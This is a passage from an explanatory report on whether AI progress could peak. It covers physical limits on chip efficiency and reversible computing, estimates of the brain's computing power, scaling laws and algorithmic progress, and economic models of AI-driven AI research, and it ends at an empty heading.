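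Newer chips have achieved only a small part of that possible improvement. Based on the speed and estimated power in heise's *Microsoft Azure*, Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, 1.6 times as many as the H100. NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips and a total 16-bit speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 2.7 times as many operations per joule as an H100 performs using 1,700 watts, a figure that includes cooling and other equipment. This leaves a possible further improvement of between 75-fold and 125-fold.

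The gap is wider for 4-bit numbers. The Maia 200 chip performs over 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second within 750 watts, according to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, and the estimated limit on efficiency is about 350 times as high. The gap widens because going from 16 bits to 4 makes real chips only eight or nine times as fast, instead of 16 times. Smaller numbers need less arithmetic circuitry, but much of the rest of the chip stays the same size.

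Epoch AI has measured gains of 30–40% a year. At that rate, another hundredfold improvement would take 14 to 18 years. If the true limit is five times lower, chips could reach it in the mid-2030s.

The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, which sold for $30,000 in August 2023, would use about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If chips reached the limit and became free, and electricity stayed at the same price, a dollar would buy at most about 2,000 times as much computing as it did in 2023. This maximum applies only to this kind of chip, because the estimate leaves out alternatives such as chips that calculate inside their memory, analogue chips and chips that recover the energy they use.

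### The cost of erasing a bit

Thermodynamics sets a much lower limit on energy. Only operations that lose information must give off a minimum amount of heat. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, credits this rule to the physicist Rolf Landauer. It corrected a speculation from the 1950s by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that every logical operation must give off such heat.

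Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before, so that two possible states of the memory become one. But the laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must survive somewhere, and if the computer keeps no record of it, it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. Those molecules now have twice as many possible arrangements, which raises their entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T this means giving off at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 27 °C, or 300 kelvin, that comes to

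1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026), a theory paper, cites a 2012 experiment that verified the principle and a more precise 2014 test.

The Maia 200 uses about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each 4-bit operation, 26 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the chip's inefficiency, because each operation erases many bits. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the information about which pair it was is lost. If each of the 30 to 3,000 switches in an efficient 4-bit circuit erases about one bit, the chip uses between 9,000 and 900,000 times the minimum energy. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing low-energy circuits, similarly puts the energy of an ordinary switch at roughly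 a million times the Landauer limit.

Conventional chips can't close the gap to Landauer's limit. A switch that held its state with only the Landauer energy would flip at random, because the heat in the chip supplies about as much energy. Holding a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times more. Heat also limits how small transistors can be, since smaller ones need less energy to switch. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that a transistor's gate can't be shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres before heat starts to flip it, although other materials might allow shorter gates. The wires add to the energy use. Even at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 4-bit operation would use about 74,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, so conventional silicon will stop improving long before Landauer's limit matters directly.

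### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid the limit set by Landauer's rule by not losing information. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing. The inputs can be worked out from the outputs, so the gate erases nothing and has no minimum energy use. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the other two. Fixing inputs in similar ways gives NOT and copying, so a computer made only of Toffoli gates can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can.

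A computer that couldn't erase anything would soon fill up with intermediate results. The physicist Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. In his method, as Works in Progress describes it, the computer finishes a calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until the rest of its memory is back where it started. This roughly doubles the number of steps, but nothing needs erasing.

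Reversible computing appeals to engineers mainly because it can save energy that ordinary circuits waste, a benefit that has little to do with Landauer's limit. An ordinary gate discards a bit by letting its electric charge drain away, which wastes all the energy stored in the gate. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers its voltages gradually and returns most of the charge to the power supply. According to *RENESIS*, the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed uses about a tenth of the energy per operation.

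At present, AI developers would lose money by doing this. Replacing one H100 with ten chips of the same price, each running at a tenth of the speed, would save about $2,700 on electricity over five years but add $270,000 in chip costs. Reversible circuits also need additional wiring and extra steps to undo intermediate results. They would make sense if chips became much cheaper relative to electricity, or if developers couldn't get more power at any reasonable price.

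The most advanced commercial attempt at reversible computing is Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire Computing. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports that the chip cuts power use by around 30% and that the company's leaders call it a proof of concept. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder circuit, which is consistent with that saving. These are the company's own results, and nobody outside the company had verified its initial tests when Kahn (2025) reported on them in *Fortune*.

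Vaire built its adder on a 22-nanometre process, several generations behind the leading edge, and an adder is much simpler than an AI processor. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. It cites theoretical estimates of a gain of up to 4,000-fold, but the measured gain so far is less than twofold.

Laboratory devices have come much closer to Landauer's limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, about 35 times the minimum for erasing a bit. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes circuits that compute with the spins of single electrons at 4 kelvin, and calculates that they could use less than kT ln 2 per gate, though nobody has built such a computer. Refrigeration offsets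 part of the gain in both cases, since even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to remove one joule of heat from something at 4 kelvin.

### The ultimate laptop

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even a computer that erases nothing. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that can be told apart from the old one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because it divides the energy too. Lloyd applied the limit to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

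The biophysicist Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit earlier, based on the minimum energy needed to communicate a bit. Critics objected that he had misread the quantum relation between energy and time. Lloyd's version uses a later theorem that avoids the mistake.

Neither bound is useful to an engineer. Nearly all the energy in Lloyd's calculation is in the mass of the laptop's atoms. To compute with it, the laptop would have to convert all its mass into energy, equivalent to 21 million tonnes of TNT, and control that energy perfectly. Ordinary chips also use billions of electrons to register a single bit, because this makes them reliable and easier to manufacture. Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone will ever reach the limit. Some quantum logic gates already work at the maximum speed for the tiny energies they use, so the physics is sound, but nobody knows how to scale this up to anything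 like a kilogram.

Today's computers are extremely far from the limits set by physics. NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second. If that number doubled every two years without interruption, it would take more than 220 years to reach Lloyd's figure, so this limit can't be the reason for a peak in AI this century.

### The brain's 20 watts

The brain is a better guide to what is possible, because it exists and works at body temperature. How much computing it does is hard to say, since neurons don't perform floating-point operations. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, asked how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several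 methods:

| Method | Calculation | Result, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Count signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from image recognition | a program that sorts ten images a second uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina, simple version | 10⁹ calculations a second to detect edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
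| Scale up from the retina, neural network models | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Apply Landauer's limit to 20 watts | one bit erased per operation | at most 7 × 10²¹ |

He gave the most weight to the first method. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections (synapses). Each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, sending a signal across all its outgoing synapses each time. The simplest model of a signal's effect needs one FLOP, and allowing up to 100 leaves room for complications such as learning. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, which includes Kurzweil's older estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

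Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. He presented these as rough personal judgements on an unsettled question. The lower figure could be far too low if single neurons do complicated calculations. One detailed neural network model of a neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

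The estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), applies the signal-counting method to Nvidia's V100 chip. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the method would overestimate it 200,000-fold. Brains may be similarly redundant. In one study, about ten variables were enough to describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons.

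Dividing 20 watts by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation:

| System | Joules per operation | Multiple of the energy to erase one bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 250 million |
| Maia 200, 4-bit | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26 million |
| Brain, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s matches it | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| Estimated limit of conventional silicon, 4-bit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74,000 |

On this estimate, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as the H100 and four times as efficient as the Maia 200. But the estimate is very uncertain. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, both chips are already more efficient than it is. If matching it takes 10¹⁷, the brain is about as efficient as conventional silicon can ever be. The table slightly overstates the chips' efficiency, because it uses their maximum speed and leaves out cooling and separate equipment, whereas the brain's 20 watts cover everything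 it does.

The brain shows that physics allows a machine with human-level abilities to weigh about 1.4 kilograms and use less power than most laptops, which rules out one version of the peak argument. Conventional silicon may even be able to match the brain's energy efficiency. At the limit Ho and colleagues estimated, 20 watts would power about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain.

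It would be surprising if physical limits stopped machines at the human level, although the brain alone doesn't prove that machines can go further. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on food, grow from a small genome and work with slow, unreliable parts. Engineers face none of these restrictions, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain. Whether some limits apply to any mind, however fast, is a separate question.

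The comparison also doesn't show whether anyone knows how to build such a machine. There is probably already enough raw computing power to run one. At 4-bit precision, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site would provide 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That equals 1.4 million brains on Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, and slightly more than one brain even if each needed 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's estimate covers only arithmetic, so memory and communication between chips could still be insufficient.

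The harder problem is the software, which Carlsmith thought might be extremely difficult to create. Developers now create it by training, which takes far more computing than running the trained system. He gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A computer that could run a human-level mind might therefore not be nearly powerful enough to train one, unless engineers find a training method that needs less computing.

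## If computing grew more slowly, could better algorithms keep AI improving?

Better algorithms could probably keep AI improving for years after growth in computing slowed, but more slowly than now. Researchers discover and test algorithms by running large experiments, so they would also make fewer discoveries if computing were scarce. AI systems that do AI research could make up some of the loss. They don't yet seem to help enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips and staff, but estimates of the shortfall range from less than twofold to tenfold.

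### What a scaling law predicts

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. This is the work behind the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The team fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data.

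Some of the team's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents had made the predictions worse still, so the corrected formula needs its decimals:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

The advice to developers still holds. The corrected formula gives about 20 training tokens per parameter, as the team's other two methods did, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the original findings.

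The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974. With ten times the compute, a developer could make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large. The loss would fall by less than 3%, to 1.921, because most of it is E, which no amount of training removes. The reducible error, the part above E, would fall by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104.

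If a developer always divides compute between model and data in the best way, the reducible error is proportional to

compute^(−ab/(a + b))

With a at about 0.35 and b at about 0.37, the exponent is −0.18. Halving the reducible error therefore takes about 47 times as much compute, and halving it twice takes about 2,200 times as much. Under the formula, improvement never stops, but each further halving takes far more compute than the last.

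### Why the floor is not a ceiling

E exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. After the words "my phone number is", even a perfect reasoner who had never met the writer could only guess the digits. The value of E depends on the kind of text and on how a program divides it into tokens. The value is also an extrapolation, and the original fit gave 1.69 instead of 1.82.

A model that reached this floor would still be extremely capable. It would predict the last line of a proof as well as the preceding lines allow, which means it could do the mathematics. The loss is also an average over all tokens, and hard thinking affects only a few of them, so a large gain in ability can reduce the loss only slightly. For example, two readers of a detective story might predict almost every word equally well, though only one can work out who the murderer is.

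*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. The curve flattened a little at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. Two families are limited evidence, but they show no sign that abilities stop growing as the loss approaches E.

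The floor also applies only to predicting text. A model that learns by trying to solve problems is trained for a different goal, and the formula doesn't predict how well it can do.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from two methods that the formula leaves out, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before an answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for learning from text. If compute grows fivefold a year, that equals almost a year and a half of growth from hardware and spending. But reasoning models cost much more to use.

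Part of this gain may be a one-time catch-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly because they had started with so little of it. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training compute, and total training compute grows fivefold a year. The developer can increase reinforcement learning twentyfold a year by raising its share to 4%, then 16%, then 64%. In the fourth year, another twentyfold increase would need more compute than the developer has, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

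Longer reasoning has a similar problem. A model that writes ten times as much before answering needs about ten times as much compute per answer, so users pay for the improvement every time they use it. Cheaper inference helps, but reasoning length seems unlikely to grow tenfold every few years.

The post predicted that growth in time horizons would return to its slower, pre-2024 rate in 2026 or 2027. The Epoch index had shown no such slowdown by September 2026. Developers have published little about how gains from reinforcement learning depend on compute, so outsiders can't tell how close the catch-up is to ending.

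If the slowdown comes, the gains already made will remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, time horizons are about ten times as long as they would otherwise be. That is roughly two years of progress at the old rate, and developers got it without increasing their compute any faster than before. So a new method can make up for slower growth in computing, at least for a while, but nobody can count on the next one arriving when it's needed.

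### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by fitting a formula to the results of many past models and attributing to algorithms whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore ends up in the estimate for algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, and their estimates have the same weakness.

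*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency grew nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. A simpler check in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rate. The training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates collected in that paper range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The lowest is for small training runs, and the highest counts improvements to the whole process, including reinforcement learning.

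Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components individually improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with allowances for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

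Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. If the trend continued, it would be about 350-fold at the scale of a typical notable model of 2023. The Chinchilla rule also helps more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could explain. In very small runs, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's Law.

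The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. And the study ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

If the finding is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from one invention whose advantage grew with the size of training runs. Whether algorithms appear to improve at all can depend on the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, a series of ever larger models uses the same algorithm throughout. Its efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at exactly twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the apparent progress comes entirely from scale.

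### What slower computing would do to algorithms

Limits on computing could slow the improvement of algorithms in two ways. Developers would no longer get the growing benefit of methods that work best at large scale, and they would find it harder to discover new methods. An idea that would save a lot of computing in a huge training run may look useless or even harmful in a small test.

The table gives rough estimates, based on the scaling law, of how long it would take to halve the reducible error with training compute growing at today's rate, at the much slower rate of about 1.6-fold a year that might follow later in the decade, and not growing. A threefold gain in efficiency counts as three times as much compute.

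| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms stop improving | Algorithms improve threefold a year regardless | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.6 times | 8.2 years | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| none | never | 3.5 years | never |

If algorithms improve at their own pace, the drop from fivefold to 1.6-fold growth in compute makes progress about 1.7 times slower. If their improvement depends entirely on compute, the same drop makes progress about 3.4 times slower. The bottom row is the only case in which progress continues under one assumption and stops under the other.

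Cunningham and colleagues point out that the evidence comes from a period when compute was growing fast. Developers who expected ever larger training runs had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large runs. If compute were fixed, they would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. The truth probably lies between the last two columns.

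Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the pessimistic assumption. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency depends on the compute available for experiments. Both kinds of compute have grown steadily together, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute.

They then applied this rule to OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the earlier trend suggests. It would reach 80% seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown.

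The model's dates already look too late. Time horizons have grown much faster since 2024 without a matching rise in the growth of compute, which the model doesn't allow for. The longest measured horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026. If it kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins. The model might still hold for later milestones, but it also assumes that extra research labour, human or AI, makes no difference, and AI may soon provide a great deal of it.

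### AI systems as AI researchers

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could do the same. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, though many also use the term when people still do most of the work.

AI has begun to help with its own development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. The increase in code may not reflect an equal increase in progress.

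The loop can speed up or fade away, depending on how quickly research gets harder. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

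- λ is at most 1 and describes how researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- β is greater than 0 and describes how ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate of A halves each time A doubles. This is "fishing out", since the easiest fish are the first to be caught.

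With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down. But if AI systems do the research, better algorithms also increase the number of researchers, because the same computers can run more of them. L then becomes compute multiplied by A, and for a fixed amount of compute the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the growth rate rises by 7% each time efficiency doubles, and progress accelerates. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, the growth rate falls by 7% with each doubling. Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on a small difference between two numbers that are hard to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the evidence favours acceleration if AI takes over the research.

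Ord notes that this version of the model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Real systems could improve in both ways, so he thinks the model may understate what is possible. However, the equation also rules out a peak. When β is larger than λ, growth keeps slowing but never ends. Ord warns that this results from the simple formula, and that more flexible equations can easily produce a peak.

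*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives an example of how self-improvement could reach a limit. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, the system never exceeds twice its original level, however many generations follow. But shrinking gains don't always add up to a limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceed any total, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10. Whether self-improvement has a ceiling therefore depends on how fast the gains shrink.

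### Why experiments limit the gain

Jones's equation includes researchers but not the computers they need for experiments. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and programming and four for running experiments. However much AI researchers shorten the first part, the experiments still take four weeks.

| Speed of thinking and programming | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
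|---|---|---|
| normal | 10 weeks | none |
| 2 times | 7 weeks | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 4.6 weeks | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 4.06 weeks | 2.46 times |
| unlimited | 4 weeks | 2.5 times |

Even unlimited researchers would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. If the developer doubles the compute for experiments, the experiments take two weeks and the maximum speed-up rises to five times. Once researchers are plentiful, progress therefore depends on the supply of compute, which this scenario assumes is growing more slowly.

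Experiments already use most of developers' research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

The example assumes that better researchers need just as many experiments. But they might choose more promising ones, catch mistakes before a run starts or learn more from small models. If they needed only half the experiments, the maximum would again be five times. Nobody knows how far skill can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe one inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in prices and wages.

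Some direct evidence comes from NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents find their first improvements cheaply but then run out of easy ones, and their results roughly level off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This suggests that running agents for longer can't replace building better ones. But the agents' results come from a single run, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study leaves out several newer models.

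### How fast the loop can turn

Self-improvement also takes time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the same computers they are working to make faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

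Ord shows that this result depends on the rounds becoming shorter without limit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite too, however large each improvement is.

For example, suppose that no round in Solomonoff's story can take less than a month. The first five doublings take almost four years, and after that computer speed doubles every month. Speed would still increase about 4,000-fold each year, but that rate would no longer rise. For a given improvement per round, the shortest possible round limits how fast computers can improve.

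How long a round takes depends on what the AI is improving. It can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's lithography machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally level off as it approached some limit.

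This makes runaway growth harder to achieve, but a limit on speed alone doesn't bring a peak any closer.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stayed the same. They estimated the strength of the loop in three steps:

1. More research effort improves algorithms. Both have grown about threefold a year, so a 1% increase in effort seems to raise algorithmic efficiency by about 1%.
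2. Better algorithms make AI more capable. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch index.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort. The size of this effect is unknown.

The loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points increase research effort 2.7-fold, enough to produce the next 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. That is about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to keep growing.

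A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9% a point, its strength is about 0.6, so every 1% of progress from people and chips eventually leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the contribution from people and chips stopped growing, progress would continue at a falling rate.

The gains might also be uneven. AI systems could become very good at speeding up their own training, where a program can measure success, and improve much less at everything else. Some of what they can optimise is already close to its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's maximum speed, for instance, even perfect code can only make it twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that end when another part of the process becomes the obstacle.

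Naam is more sceptical. In an essay on *Noahpinion*, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. By Naam's reading, their time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes in July 2026, while an extrapolation from benchmarks gives about four hours for a leading model at that time. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ but doesn't think this explains a 16-fold gap.

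Most of the disagreement over the strength of the loop may be about how much AI helps researchers now. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop is too weak by a factor of 1.7 if AI gives researchers a fourfold gain in productivity, and by a factor of about 3.5 if the gain is twofold. Naam's range corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. The evidence doesn't show which estimate is right. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa argued that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies more than a twofold gain for its researchers from coding agents alone. In METR's later study, Anthropic's staff claimed a twelvefold gain, but METR gave that figure little weight.

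Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the economists behind the calculation, are less confident than Naam that progress won't run away. In a note on the paper, they write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Smith finds Naam's argument cogent but thinks it rests on many assumptions. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become superhuman in most respects even if progress doesn't run away.

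Naam expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, so his estimate gives little support to the idea of a peak. It is more relevant to what happens if growth in computing slows around 2028. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI takes over 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. If both dates are roughly right, computing will grow slowly for several years while people still do an important part of the research.

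## Must we understand human cognition to build a machine that matches it?

We probably don't need to understand human cognition to build a machine that matches it. Machines already beat the best people at chess and Go and solve research-level mathematics problems, and none of them came out of a theory of how people think. People can therefore build things they don't understand. But developers who don't know how a system works have trouble finding its gaps or guaranteeing its behaviour, and this can slow them down.

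### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic case that we must, first in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time wrote programs as explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that expert skill does not consist of rules. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver responds to the hill, the traffic and the sound of the engine. An experienced driver who is asked for the rule usually gives the one for learners, which they stopped following years ago.

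He also argued more generally that every rule has exceptions. A driver stops at a red light unless a police officer waves the cars through, but still stops if the officer is waving at somebody else. A further rule could cover each exception, but that rule would have exceptions too. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some features of a situation stand out as relevant, whereas a computer with a list of facts has no such background.

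Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based AI. The expert systems of the 1980s, which encoded specialists' knowledge as thousands of rules, failed on cases their authors hadn't foreseen. But his argument shows only that people can't write their skills down, which doesn't rule out machines that learn skills from examples, as neural networks do. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus treated neural networks as a more serious prospect, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human bodies and needs.

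### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence, would arrive around 2045. They argued that faster hardware only runs existing software faster. Smarter software, they wrote in a passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces, requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which science had barely begun to develop.

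The complexity brake was their reason for expecting slow progress. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. In their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), neuroscientists find more variation in the brain the more closely they look at it. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, and some force researchers to reopen questions they had thought settled.

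This is the effect economists call "fishing out", applied to neuroscience. It slows progress without ending it, and Allen and Greaves claimed no more than that. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near. Landgrebe and Smith, a scientist and a philosopher, go much further and say that systems more powerful than humans are impossible.

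AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's essay into steps, which makes its weakest point easier to see. The essay allowed three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves wrote most about the brain. They dismissed creation from scratch because AI research did not seem to be speeding up and because the complexity brake would affect it too. AI Impacts objects that they did not measure progress in either field, so readers could not tell whether slow progress would take 30 years or 300. The neural network that set off the current boom appeared the year after the essay.

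### Kurzweil's reply

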